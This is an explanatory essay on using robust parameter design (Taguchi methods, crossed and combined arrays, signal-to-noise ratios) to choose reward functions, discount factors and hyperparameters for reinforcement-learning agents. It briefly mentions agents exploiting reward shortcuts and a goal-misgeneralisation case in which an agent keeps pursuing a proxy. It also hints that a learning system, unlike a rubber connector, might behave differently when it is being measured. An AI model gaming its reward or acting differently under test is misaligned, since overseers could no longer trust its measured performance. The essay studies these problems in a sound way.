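# Robust parameter design for choosing rewards, discounts and training settings

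## Choosing one training objective for many conditions of use

Robust parameter design is an engineering method for choosing a product's settings so that it works consistently well under conditions its maker does not control. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Whoever trains the program must choose the scoring rule and many other settings, and will often use the program in conditions that differ from those it trained in. Can robust parameter design help with these choices?

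In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in simulation and only on flat ground. The robot then coped with stairs, slippery ground and thick bushes because the controller had adjustable gait parameters, such as stepping frequency and foot height, which a human operator changed by remote control. No single gait worked in every condition. Sprinting on a slippery surface worked with fast stepping but failed with slow stepping, while stairs needed slow stepping and a high foot swing. A wide stance protected the robot against shoves but made running less efficient.

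Most robots have no operator to change the gait, so their designers have to settle these matters before training. Margolis and Agrawal also trained a controller without adjustable gaits. In simulation, it stayed up for the whole ten-second test on flat ground. On ground scattered with platforms up to 16 cm high, it stayed up for an average of 83% of the test. They had fixed a scoring rule with twelve separately weighted terms, a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.001, among other settings. If they had known only that the floor would vary, which of these numbers should they have chosen differently?

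### What the designer fixes and what the agent learns

The agent is the program being trained. At each step it is in some state, which for the robot includes its joint angles and speeds and the direction of gravity. Fifty times a second, it picks an action, which for the robot is a target position for each of its twelve joints. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action. For a robot, this rule depends on physics such as friction, weight and motor strength. The policy, which training produces, is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

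The reward function gives the agent a number at each step. Training pushes the policy towards the largest expected discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A small change in γ can greatly change how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 61% of its weight, but with γ = 0.97 it keeps only about 22%. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tried both values on the same humanoid robot and found that the better one depended on the task. The lower value helped when the robot only had to walk at a commanded speed, and the higher one helped when it had to follow a whole dance.

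Everything else the designer fixes before training is a training setting, or hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, the size of the neural network or the number of practice steps.

The same terms apply to language models, though less neatly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete. For an answer of T tokens with final reward R, the return from the start is γ^(T−1)R. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so length doesn't affect the return, and developers rarely try other values. Any lower value favours short answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 200 tokens earns about 82% of the full reward and one of 1,000 tokens earns about 37%.

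Researchers who tried lower discount factors found that they could use them to control length. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discounting shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 22% for one model and 13% for another, with no significant change in accuracy. *GEM* (2025) reports a similar effect in a game where a small model guessed a number between 1 and 50. Smaller discount factors drove the model towards the fewest turns possible, about 5.6, which only repeated halving of the range achieves.

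The designer needs a task metric, such as time without falling, because none of these returns measures what the designer wants. The Go1's reward, for example, includes small penalties for joint acceleration and jerky commands, but only to encourage a gait that works on a real floor. The metric has to stay separate from the reward for two reasons. First, agents can exploit shortcuts in a reward and miss the true task, a risk that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes. Second, returns under different reward functions are not comparable. Doubling every reward, for instance, doubles the return without changing the best behaviour.

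The choice of metric can change which option ranks best. On the platforms, Margolis and Agrawal's robot held its commanded speed best when pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together. But pronking also tied for the shortest survival, at 82% of the test. Trotting tracked speed a little worse and lasted for 88% of the test. A designer has to choose between speed tracking and staying upright before judging which gait is more robust.

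### From product design to training

A company that sells cake mix decides how much flour, sugar and baking powder goes into the box. It can't control the customer's oven, which may run cold, or the baking time. But it can vary both in its test kitchen and look for a recipe that comes out well across the whole range. This method is called robust parameter design, and the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi popularised it. *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024), a paper on optimising computer simulations, describes the method's aim as making a response less sensitive to uncontrollable noise factors by choosing control parameters carefully.

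The flour and sugar are control factors. The oven temperature and baking time are noise factors because they vary in use, though the maker can set them in a test. The response is the quality of the cake. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) applies the same method to software, with a database as one example. Engineers cannot control how many read and write requests a database receives in use, but they can generate any workload in an experiment.

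Robust parameter design depends on control-by-noise interactions, in which the effect of a noise factor depends on a control factor. If a cold oven spoiled every recipe by the same amount, no choice of recipe would reduce the damage. The Go1 data contain a modest example of such an interaction. All four named gaits survived the full test on flat ground, but on platforms their survival ranged from 82% to 88%. A designer can therefore reduce the effect of terrain through the choice of gait.

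Carried over to training, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Part of the method | Walking robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Control factor: reward | Weights on speed tracking, joint torque, foot slip | Credit for a correct answer, penalty for bad format |
| Control factor: discount factor | 0.97 or 0.99 in the work of Seo and colleagues | Nearly always 1 |
| Control factor: training settings | Learning rate, network size, range of floors in the simulator | Learning rate, mix of training prompts, limit on turns |
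| Noise factors | Friction, load, delay in the motors, shoves | Type of user, language, length of conversation, available tools |
| Response: task metric | Time without falling, error in speed | Share of problems solved, cost per answer |

The friction of the customer's floor is listed as a noise factor, but the range of floors in the simulator is listed among the training settings because the designer chooses it, which makes it a control factor. Robot designers routinely vary properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns under many conditions, a practice known as domain randomisation. Margolis and Agrawal drew the friction coefficient from 0.40 to 1.00. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a much wider range, 0.05 to 1.5, and adds up to 5 kg to the body to allow for navigation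 equipment. Cake mix has no equivalent control factor, since a recipe does not learn from the ovens in the test kitchen.

A reward weight affects behaviour only through training, so its effect depends on the learning context, which is the combination of algorithm, training settings and environment in which the reward function is used. *FastTD3* (2025) describes two learning algorithms that produced notably different walking gaits from the same reward function, and the researchers had to strengthen the penalties to get a smooth gait from one of them. A designer who varies only the floor in tests assumes that the rest of the learning context will stay the same.

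Existing work on robust reinforcement learning mostly addresses a different problem from robust parameter design. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Successor Features* that robust methods hold the reward fixed, allow the dynamics to range over a set of possibilities, and look for a policy that does well in the worst case or on average. A separate line of work keeps the dynamics fixed and varies the reward. Robust parameter design would instead choose the reward, discount factor and settings that training uses to produce a policy.

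### Transfer with and without retraining

A reward can work in other conditions in two senses. In transfer with retraining, a new agent trained in the new conditions with the same reward learns to do the task there. In transfer without retraining, an agent trained once still behaves well when someone moves it to the new conditions unchanged. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses "zero-shot" for the requirement that an agent generalise to a new task or domain with no practice there.

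A little notation pins the difference down. Write x for everything the designer fixes and z for a condition of use. Let π(x, z) be the policy that training with x produces in condition z, and let M(π, z) be the task metric when policy π runs in condition z. Then:

- With retraining, the quantity of interest is M(π(x, z), z). The training conditions move along with the conditions of use.
- Without retraining, it is M(π(x, z₀), z). The original training conditions z₀ stay where they were while z varies.

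In both cases, a robust x keeps M high on average and steady as z changes. The x that is most robust in one case may not be the most robust in the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an objective that works under new conditions only if the agent is retrained for them. The agent moves around a grid, earning +1 for each apple and −1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which carry no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are therefore useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster, which made shields worthless, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. An agent trained with the same reward on 200-step episodes stopped favouring shields once the monsters were gone.

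The reward was right in both conditions, but the policy learned from short episodes failed. The fix was to lengthen the training episodes, a training setting in the table's terms, without changing the reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step episodes.

A change in the agent's body can cause the same gap. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to run forwards. A new agent trained on the true reward in the damaged body scored 315.5 on average, while a policy carried over from the intact body scored −58.8 and did not move forward. The comparison is slightly uneven because the carried-over policy had learned by imitating an expert, not from the reward, though it was close to the best possible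 on the intact ant. A new agent also did poorly in the damaged body, scoring −44.8, when it was trained on a reward that an algorithm had inferred from demonstrations on the intact ant.

A manufactured product resembles the case without retraining, since nobody reformulates the cake mix for each kitchen. A robot or language model shipped with a frozen policy is in the same position. Some systems fall in between, such as the controller Jeen describes for heating and cooling buildings, which collects three hours of data on site before it takes over.

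Most studies of training settings either measure how well a setting transfers after retraining or do not vary the conditions. Seo and colleagues compared discount factors by training new agents for each value and scoring them on the task they had practised. *GEM* did the same with its guessing game. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* went further by testing larger models on datasets they had not trained on, but it picked a discount factor separately for each model and dataset, so it does not show how a single value would have performed across all of them.

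In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) deliberately tested whether a reward function transfers when new agents are trained with it. Metoyer searched for the reward function whose agents had the most success on two grid-world puzzles, then used it to train new agents on a third puzzle that the search had not used. It beat the three registered alternatives there, including training on the task reward alone, but only 4 of 20 training runs solved the puzzle, against 20 of 20 for a reward that Metoyer had fitted by hand to that puzzle's key and locked door. The result is useful to someone who plans to retrain for each new task, but it gives little evidence of how one of those agents would behave if its surroundings changed after training.

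The test without retraining, which matches a shipped product, also takes less computing time, provided that the method's six main assumptions hold for something that learns. Suppose a designer wants to try eight combinations of reward and settings on each of nine kinds of floor, a plan called a crossed array. With retraining, that takes 72 training runs. Seo and colleagues need fifteen minutes per run on one graphics card, so the plan would take 18 hours, before any repeats to average out the luck of individual runs. Without retraining, it takes eight training runs, or two hours, plus 72 trials of finished policies, which need much less computing time than training runs.

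## How robust parameter design works and what it assumes

Taguchi applied the method in Japan in the 1950s and introduced it to the United States in the 1980s, according to *Taguchi Designs*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Engineers had always wanted products that work well under conditions nobody controls, such as airliners that fly about as well in a thunderstorm as in clear air. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, which accompanies Montgomery's textbook on designing experiments, credits Taguchi with realising that planned experiments could be a formal part of reaching that goal.

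Taguchi split development into three stages. In system design, engineers choose the basic arrangement, such as the type of circuit for measuring an unknown resistance. In parameter design, they choose the values of its parts, such as the resistors and the power supply, so that outside variation affects the output as little as possible. In tolerance design, they decide how precisely the factory must make each part. Tighter tolerances cost money, so ReliaSoft's *Robust Parameter Design*, a guide from a software company, reserves them for when parameter design has not achieved the required quality. Parameter design may cost almost nothing, since one resistor value often costs no more than another.

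### Running the experiment

The textbook supplement follows an experiment that D. M. Byrne and S. Taguchi published in 1987. They wanted to attach a rubbery connector to a nylon tube for a car engine so that it would take as much force as possible to pull off.

They first listed four control factors: the interference (how tightly the parts fit), the connector's wall thickness, the insertion depth and the percentage of adhesive in a dip applied beforehand. They also listed three noise factors: the time, temperature and humidity of the conditioning period before the pull.

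Next the engineers built two arrays, which are lists of combinations to try. The inner array covers the control factors. Four factors at three levels each make 81 combinations, and a standard array called L9 picks out nine of them so that each level of one factor meets each level of every other factor exactly once. The outer array covers the noise factors, which were conditioning time (24 or 120 hours), temperature (72°F or 150°F) and humidity (25% or 75%). These make eight combinations, and the engineers used all of them. They then tested every row of the inner array under every row of the outer one, a design called a crossed array, which took 72 tests.

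Each row of the table below summarises eight tests of one design. The standard deviations follow from the individual readings in the supplement.

| Interference | Wall | Depth | Adhesive | Mean force | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Thin | Shallow | Low | 17.5 | 3.6 | 24.0 |
| Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 19.5 | 2.9 | 25.5 |
| Low | Thick | Deep | High | 19.0 | 2.9 | 25.3 |
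| Medium | Thin | Medium | High | 20.1 | 2.6 | 25.9 |
| Medium | Medium | Deep | Low | 22.8 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Medium | Thick | Shallow | Medium | 19.2 | 3.4 | 25.3 |
| High | Thin | Deep | Medium | 19.8 | 3.0 | 25.7 |
| High | Medium | Shallow | High | 18.3 | 3.7 | 24.9 |
| High | Thick | Medium | Low | 21.2 | 3.9 | 26.2 |

Taguchi's usual analysis, which the supplement calls "pick the winner", considers the factors one at a time. The three designs with low interference averaged 18.7, the three with medium interference 20.7 and the three with high interference 19.8, so the engineer picks medium. The engineer does the same for the other factors, then repeats the comparisons with the signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is always better.

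The experiment also showed a control-by-noise interaction. When humidity rose from 25% to 75%, the average force fell by about 1.3 at low interference and rose by about 1.7 at high interference. At medium interference it changed by only 0.3. Connectors with medium interference were both the strongest and the least sensitive to humidity.

Some products also need a step that moves the mean onto a target. The connector had no target, since more force was always better, but ReliaSoft's guide gives the example of a chemical product that should have a pH of 7. The control factors are the concentrations of three reactants, and the noise factor is the ambient temperature. Testing eight recipes at four temperatures takes 32 runs. Two combinations of reactant levels make the pH equally steady, and the engineer chooses the one that brings the average closer to 7. The third reactant affects neither the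 average nor the steadiness, so the engineer can set it at the cheapest level. When there is a target, ReliaSoft recommends reducing the variation first and then adjusting the mean. When larger or smaller is always better, it recommends the reverse order.

The last step is to confirm the choice with new tests. Byrne and Taguchi settled on medium interference, a thin wall, medium depth and little adhesive, partly because the thin wall was much cheaper. None of the nine designs had that combination, so they ran five more tests on it and reported good results. They ran all five with the three noise factors at their low levels, the condition that had produced the weakest connectors on average in the main experiment (16.4, against 19.7 overall). The tests could therefore show that the new design held up in a hard condition, but not how much its strength would vary between conditions.

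### Quadratic loss

A factory traditionally accepts a part if it falls within set limits and rejects it otherwise. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, give the example of a resistor that should measure 5 ohms, give or take 0.10. One of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 fails, although their quality hardly differs. Taguchi instead assigned a cost to any departure from the target m:

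L(y) = k(y − m)²

The constant k converts squared distance into money. If a resistor at the limit costs its users $0.30, then 0.30 = k × 0.10², so k is $30 per squared ohm. A resistor that is 0.05 ohms off costs 7.5 cents, a quarter as much. Taguchi meant L to cover the losses a product causes society after it leaves the factory, including repairs and the customer's lost time.

The average of this loss splits neatly in two. Let μ be the mean of y and σ² its variance, and write y − m as (y − μ) + (μ − m). Squaring and taking the expected value gives

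E[L] = k{E[(y − μ)²] + 2(μ − m)E[y − μ] + (μ − m)²}

The middle term is zero because y is on average equal to its own mean. This leaves

E[L] = k[σ² + (μ − m)²]

Expected loss is therefore proportional to the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from the target. Maghsoodloo and colleagues conclude that engineers should first reduce the variance and then move the mean onto the target. The formula weights both terms equally, so it doesn't imply this order. The order makes sense when some control factor moves the mean without changing the variance, because the engineer can then adjust that factor last.

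When y should be as small as possible, the target is zero and the loss is ky². When y should be as large as possible, Taguchi used k/y², which in many cases gives much more weight to a high average than to consistency. Maghsoodloo and colleagues compare two samples of cable that must bear at least 1,400 pounds per square inch. The first sample ranges from 1,500 to 1,700, while the second ranges from 1,900 to 7,900 and has about 860 times the variance. The second sample still has a lower average loss, $1,091 per cable against $3,759, because even its weakest cable is stronger than the strongest in the first.

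### Signal-to-noise ratios

Taguchi did not usually ask engineers to calculate the loss directly. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each row of the inner array and looked for the settings that raised it most. The three standard versions, for n results y₁ to yₙ with mean ȳ and variance s², are:

- Target is best: SN = 10 log₁₀(ȳ² / s²)
- Larger is better: SN = −10 log₁₀[(1/n) Σ 1/yᵢ²]
- Smaller is better: SN = −10 log₁₀[(1/n) Σ yᵢ²]

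The second and third express the average loss in decibels, without k and with the sign reversed so that higher is better. A gain of 3 decibels in either one means the loss has roughly halved. The first compares the size of the mean with the spread around it. It does not include the target, so the engineer has to bring the mean onto the target in a separate step.

### A worked example

Suppose a maker of cake mix cares about the height of the cake in millimetres, y. It can put a low or a high amount of baking powder in the box (a = −1 or +1) and a small or a large amount of mix (b = −1 or +1). The customer's oven departs from the recommended temperature by z, in units chosen so that z has mean 0 and variance 1. All other variation is e, which has mean 0 and variance 4 and is independent of z. In this invented case, baking trials have shown that

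y = 70 + 5a + 4b + 6z − 5az + e

The term −5az is the control-by-noise interaction. Collecting the two terms that contain z makes its role plain:

y = (70 + 5a + 4b) + (6 − 5a)z + e

For a given recipe, a and b are fixed and only z and e vary. Both average zero, so the mean height is 70 + 5a + 4b. Multiplying a variable by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent variables add. The variance of the height is therefore (6 − 5a)² + 4.

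The next table gives each cake's height in a cool oven (z = −1) and a hot one (z = +1), leaving out e, along with the mean and the full variance.

| Baking powder (a) | Amount of mix (b) | Height at z = −1 | Height at z = +1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 50 | 72 | 61 | 125 |
| −1 | +1 | 58 | 80 | 69 | 125 |
| +1 | −1 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 5 |
| +1 | +1 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 5 |

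Extra baking powder cuts the variance from 125 to 5, while the amount of mix changes only the mean. If taller is better, the last recipe is best on both height and variance. If the cake should be 70 mm tall to fit its packaging, the second and third recipes both have mean heights 1 mm off target, but with k = 1 the second has an expected loss of 125 + 1 = 126 and the third 5 + 1 = 6. Without the interaction, every recipe would have a variance of 6² + 4 = 40.

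The same reasoning extends to many factors. If γⱼ is the effect of noise factor j, δᵢⱼ its interaction with control factor xᵢ and σⱼ² its variance, and if the noise factors are independent, the variance is

Σⱼ (γⱼ + Σᵢ δᵢⱼxᵢ)² σⱼ² + σₑ²

where σₑ² is the variance of everything else. The engineer looks for control settings that bring each bracket close to zero. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) treats a case with three control factors and three noise factors as typical.

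In the cake example, the maker's choice was easy because more baking powder both raised the mean and lowered the variance. If we reverse the sign of the interaction, so that the equation contains +5az, the variance becomes (6 + 5a)² + 4. With plenty of mix (b = +1), extra baking powder still raises the mean from 69 to 79, but it also raises the variance from 5 to 125. The low-powder cake is 68 mm in a cool oven and 70 mm in a hot one, while the high-powder cake is 68 mm and 90 mm.

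Which recipe is better depends on what the maker wants. The steadier cake has the lower expected quadratic loss for any target below 80 mm, and the taller one does for any target above that. Taguchi's ratios, calculated from the two heights, also differ on which recipe is better. The target-is-best ratio strongly favours the steady cake, at 33.8 decibels to 14.1, while the larger-is-better ratio slightly favours the tall one, at 37.7 to 36.8.

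If taller is better, the steady cake would be the wrong choice for most customers, because the other recipe is at least as tall in both ovens and is shorter only when the oven is cooler than z = −1. The same mistake is possible with a learning agent, whose task metric is often something like time without falling. A designer who only minimises variance may choose an agent that performs badly everywhere.

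### What statisticians objected to

Taguchi's ideas spread around the world, but his statistical methods caused a long controversy. Nair, Abraham and colleagues' *Taguchi's parameter design* (1992) is a 35-page panel discussion in *Technometrics* whose participants included George Box, Raymond Myers, Geoffrey Vining and John Nelder. The textbook supplement presents a common position among statisticians, which is that Taguchi was right that products should be robust and that experiments can make them so, but several of his techniques are inefficient or misleading.

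The larger-is-better and smaller-is-better ratios mix up the mean and the variation. For the latter, the supplement shows that

(1/n) Σ yᵢ² = ȳ² + [(n − 1)/n]s²

so a good score may come from a low average, a small spread or some of both. The connector data show how far this can go. Ranking the nine designs by signal-to-noise ratio gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by mean force, with one near-tie reversed. The design with the second-best ratio has the largest standard deviation of all nine. An engineer who chose by the ratio would have learned very little about steadiness. A defender can fairly answer that the ratio did its job, because it measures loss and a strong connector causes little loss even if its strength varies. But it does not then replace a separate look at the variation.

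The target-is-best ratio has a subtler problem, which León, Shoemaker and Kacker analysed in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987). Taguchi's stated aim was to minimise average quadratic loss, but in practice he maximised signal-to-noise ratios, and they asked when the two amount to the same thing. They do if the response follows a model such as

y = μ(x_d, x_a) × ε(x_d)

where the factors x_a change the mean and scale the spread in proportion. The ratio ȳ²/s² then stays the same as x_a changes. The engineer can choose x_d to maximise the ratio and afterwards use x_a to put the mean on target. A discussant in *Performance-Measures Independent of Adjustment - Discussion* agreed that maximising the ratio minimises expected loss only under certain assumptions about the loss and the product.

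The cake in the original example does not fit the model, because the amount of mix changes the mean but not the spread. With high baking powder, more mix raises the ratio from 30.0 to 31.0 decibels when calculated from the true mean and variance. An engineer who maximised the ratio would choose more mix and get an average height of 79 mm. If the target were 70 mm, the expected loss would be 5 + 9² = 86, against 6 for the recipe with less mix. Looking at the variance alone would have led the engineer to the right first step, which is to choose the high baking powder and leave the amount of mix free for adjustment.

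Box (1988) explained that using the target-is-best ratio is equivalent to taking the logarithm of every result and studying the standard deviation of those logarithms. The logarithm separates mean from spread if the spread grows in proportion to the mean. For other products, a different transformation or none may work better, and the engineer can check the data to find out.

An alternative is to model the mean and the variation separately. Vining and Myers (1990) treated them as a "dual response", and Vining, Schaub and Modigh describe the aim as putting the mean at its target and minimising the variance of the process. With separate models, the analyst can see where each aim is achievable and where the two conflict. Lin and Tu praised the approach but found deficiencies in the original procedure. On Vining and Myers's example, their simpler procedure found a solution whose mean squared error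 (the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from the target) was 25% smaller. Their procedure allows a slightly off-target mean if that reduces the variance enough, which is consistent with minimising Taguchi's own loss formula.

### The dispute over arrays

The critics also objected to the experiments. Byrne and Taguchi ran 72 tests on seven factors but still could not tell how the four control factors interacted. In an L9 array, the effect of one control factor overlaps with the interactions among the others, a problem called aliasing. For instance, if a thick wall works well only with deep insertion, an analyst may credit the gain to something else.

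Picking the level of each factor with the best average can then fail even with perfect data. The supplement gives an example with two factors, A and B, at three levels each. Level 3 of A and level 1 of B have the highest averages, so the method picks that combination, which yields 13, although level 3 of A with level 2 of B yields 14. A confirmation run would not reveal the mistake, because the result would correctly be 13, which looks like a success.

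Welch, Yu, Kang and Sacks (1990) proposed putting control and noise factors in a single list of runs, now called a combined array. They modelled the response itself, as in the cake equation, then calculated the loss from the model. Shoemaker, Tsui and Wu (1991) developed this approach, arguing that crossed arrays made experiments needlessly expensive. For the connector's seven factors, the supplement gives a combined array of 32 runs that can estimate every control-by-noise interaction, as well as the effect of each control factor separately from any two-factor interaction. It needs fewer runs partly because it tests the control factors at two levels where Byrne and Taguchi used three, so it loses some information about curved effects.

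Crossed arrays can be smaller. *Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure* (Aoki and Noro, 2022) describes a standard one that crosses eight combinations of settings for six control factors with four combinations for three noise factors, giving 32 runs. Engineers can use it to estimate all 18 control-by-noise interactions, the interactions that robustness depends on. But three of the control factors have the same pattern of levels as interactions between the other three, so engineers cannot tell those effects apart.

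Aoki and Noro searched for a version with only 24 runs but could not keep all the interactions, because 24 results cannot determine 28 unknowns (the average, the nine factor effects and the 18 interactions). Every small array saves runs by assuming that some effects are negligible. In a crossed array, these are mainly interactions among control factors, while a combined array lets the engineer choose which effects to treat as negligible.

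An engineer who does not know in advance which noise factors matter can also plan the runs in stages. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* compares this with fixed plans when any of seven models might be right. After three or four stages, the staged plan usually became more efficient than a fixed mixture of the best designs for each model. Robust Bayesian optimisation, the approach that *Targeted Variance Reduction* extends, goes further and uses all earlier results to choose each new run.

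With a crossed array, engineers often find it easier to set up one design and test it under all eight conditions before building the next. Any accident in that setup then affects all eight results, so they carry less independent information than results from eight separate setups would. Statisticians call this a split-plot experiment and have methods for analysing it, but the supplement reports no evidence that Taguchi's followers used them. Testing one trained agent on nine kinds of floor has the same structure, since chance variation in the single training run affects all nine results.

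The supplement's harshest criticism is of estimating random error by pooling the smallest effects, which can make chance variation look significant. In a 1985 experiment on shrinkage in speedometer cable casings, Quinlan pooled the seven smallest of fifteen effects, and all eight remaining effects then appeared significant. The supplement applied the same procedure to fifteen random numbers, and five of the eight largest appeared significant. When Box reanalysed the cable data in 1988, he still found effects from the two factors that Quinlan had considered most important.

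### How Taguchi's defenders replied

Taguchi's school answered that engineers should prevent interactions among control factors. Teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare recommend measuring something close to the basic physics of the product, such as a transfer of energy, because the effects of different factors are then more likely to be additive. They also recommend designing the product so that its interactions are weak. Taguchi also suggested choosing the levels of one factor according to those of another, for example by testing a different range of temperatures at each pressure. The supplement objects that these strategies generally require an unusual amount of knowledge about the process, and an engineer who knows that much has less need of the experiment.

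A second reply was that the methods work, and many companies did report successes with them. According to the supplement, most of these companies had previously relied on best guesses or changed one factor at a time, so almost any planned experiment on several factors at once would have been an improvement. It adds that many successes came from factories making cheap products in large numbers, where 72 tests may be hardly more trouble than 16 or 32. The extra tests matter more where each one is expensive, as in aerospace. The successes are therefore good evidence for planned experiments with deliberate noise, but weak evidence for signal-to-noise ratios or for crossed arrays over combined ones.

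A designer of learning agents can use the less disputed parts of robust parameter design, which are to vary the noise factors on purpose, estimate how they interact with the control factors, and examine the mean and the variation separately. Testing a finished policy takes little compute compared with training one, so the designer can use a crossed array for tests that don't require retraining and a small combined array for those that do.

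### Six assumptions

Better statistics do not remove the assumptions underneath the method. Engineers often leave these unstated because ordinary products meet them well enough.

1. The response is measured independently of the settings under test. A gauge that pulls on a connector gives a true reading of the force whether the connector has a thick wall or a thin one. If extra adhesive somehow made the gauge read high, the experiment would favour adhesive even if it did nothing for the joint.

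2. The engineer knows the important noise factors and can set them in tests. The maker of cake mix meets this with its test kitchen, provided it also has a fair idea of how much customers' ovens vary. If customers' ovens varied twice as much as the worked example supposes, the two variances in the table would be 488 and 8 instead of 125 and 5. The best recipe would be the same there, but when mean and variance conflict, a wrong estimate can change the choice. Tomizawa, Iwamoto and Nagata (2024), in *Robust Parameter Design Method for Multilevel Control Factors with Continuous Noise Factors*, point out that engineers often find it difficult to set a noise factor at chosen levels, though they can sometimes record its value as it drifts. They tested two methods for using such records in simulations. One worked under all the conditions they tried and the other under none.

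3. The noise does not depend on the control settings. In the chemical process, the weather outside is the same whichever recipe the factory uses. The cake calculation needs this too, because it gives z a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every recipe. If customers turned their ovens down whenever a cake rose quickly, the amount of baking powder would change z itself, and the formulas for the mean and variance would no longer hold.

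4. Effects are few and regular enough for small arrays. In the pH example, a single reactant accounted for the changes in the average and a single interaction for the changes in steadiness, so eight recipes were enough to find a good one. The response must also change fairly smoothly between the tested levels. An array with two levels of a factor gives no warning of a sudden failure halfway between them.

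5. The mean and variance capture what matters. This is reasonable for the resistor, where small errors in either direction cost about the same and the cost grows steadily with the error. It would be unreasonable for a part that breaks if it is 10 units off. A part that is always 1 unit off, equally often above and below the target, has a variance of 1. So does a part that is perfect 99 times in 100 and otherwise 10 units off, again equally often in each direction. Quadratic loss treats the two as equal, but only the second ever breaks.

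6. The product behaves in use as it did in the test. Rubber, nylon and glue respond to a given temperature and humidity in the same way in a laboratory as under the bonnet of a car. Repeated pulling may wear a connector out, but it can't teach the connector to hold firm only when it is attached to a gauge.

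## Trials of designed experiments and robust search on learning systems

Few researchers have tried designed experiments on learning systems, and most of those who did took only the orthogonal array from robust parameter design. When a designer crosses an array of settings with a range of noise conditions, the results show which settings keep performance steady. Without the noise conditions, the array reduces the number of training runs needed for tuning, but the results give no evidence of robustness, even if the tuned system performs well.

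Most of the trials were on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. A classifier has training settings but no reward or discount factor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Deep Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization with Orthogonal Array Tuning*, 2019) tuned networks that recognise people's movements and intentions from sensor readings. Wang and Jiang (*Optimal Hyperparameters and Structure Setting of Multi-Objective Robust CNN Systems*, 2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures. Kaur, Chauhan and colleagues (*Taguchi based Design of Sequential Convolution Neural Network*, 2022) looked for defects in photographs of steel nuts. Kodathala (*Six Sigma for Neural Networks*, 2025) sorted frames of boxing videos into fighting and breaks.

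*Determination of Reinforcement Learning Reward Parameters to Solve Path Planning* (Alfares and Khoogar, 2024) varied the reward used to train a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

| Trial | Settings varied | Training runs | Response | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four, at three levels | 9 per network and dataset (L9) | Accuracy | 80% to 99% accuracy | Grid, random and Bayesian search |
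| Wang and Jiang | Five, at four levels | 16 (L16) | Error on training pictures | 5.83% error on new pictures | Published error of 6.43% for a network of the same design |
| Kaur and colleagues | One at four levels, five at two | 16 (L16) | Accuracy and loss | 96.3% accuracy | Other runs in the array |
| Kodathala | Eight, at two levels | 12 (L12) | Five mixtures of accuracy and loss | 86.25% accuracy | Other runs in the array |
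| Alfares and Khoogar | Five reward weights, at two levels | 32 (every combination) | Share of trips that reached the goal | 98.2% success | Other runs in the experiment |

The counts leave out the final run that confirms the chosen settings. None of these researchers chose settings for their steadiness across noise conditions.

### Arrays used to save runs

Zhang and colleagues give the best evidence that arrays save effort, because they allowed two rival methods the same number of runs. They tuned two kinds of network on three datasets of brain signals, body-worn motion sensor readings and radio tag data. In all six cases, nine runs of the array gave higher accuracy than nine runs of random search or Bayesian optimisation. On the brain signals, the array beat the better rival by 7 and 13 percentage points for the two networks, but its lead was less than 1 point everywhere else. One search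 per case is a weak test, because nine random draws can be lucky or unlucky. A grid search of all 81 combinations beat the array by up to 3 points but took 2.5 to 47 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues also came close to a crossed array. They tried the same ranges of settings on all three datasets but picked the best settings for each dataset separately. They could have treated the dataset as a noise factor and looked for settings that worked well on all three. For one kind of network, the best settings were almost identical across datasets, while for the other they differed in depth and learning rate. This would be evidence about transfer with retraining, since they trained a new network for each dataset.

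Wang and Jiang use "robust" to mean that their system did well on both its training pictures and new pictures from the same collection. Four of the five values they chose were the largest available: the highest learning rate, the longest training, the most data and the deepest network. When they rescored the runs on a mixture of error and training time, they arrived at the same settings, even though these took longer to train than any of the 16 runs in the array. Time had little effect on the score because their formula divides its logarithm by 1,000. Before weighting, time contributed between 0.0026 and 0.0040, while the training error ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0967. A designer who adds up terms of a reward can make the same mistake by including a term that varies too little to have much effect on the choice.

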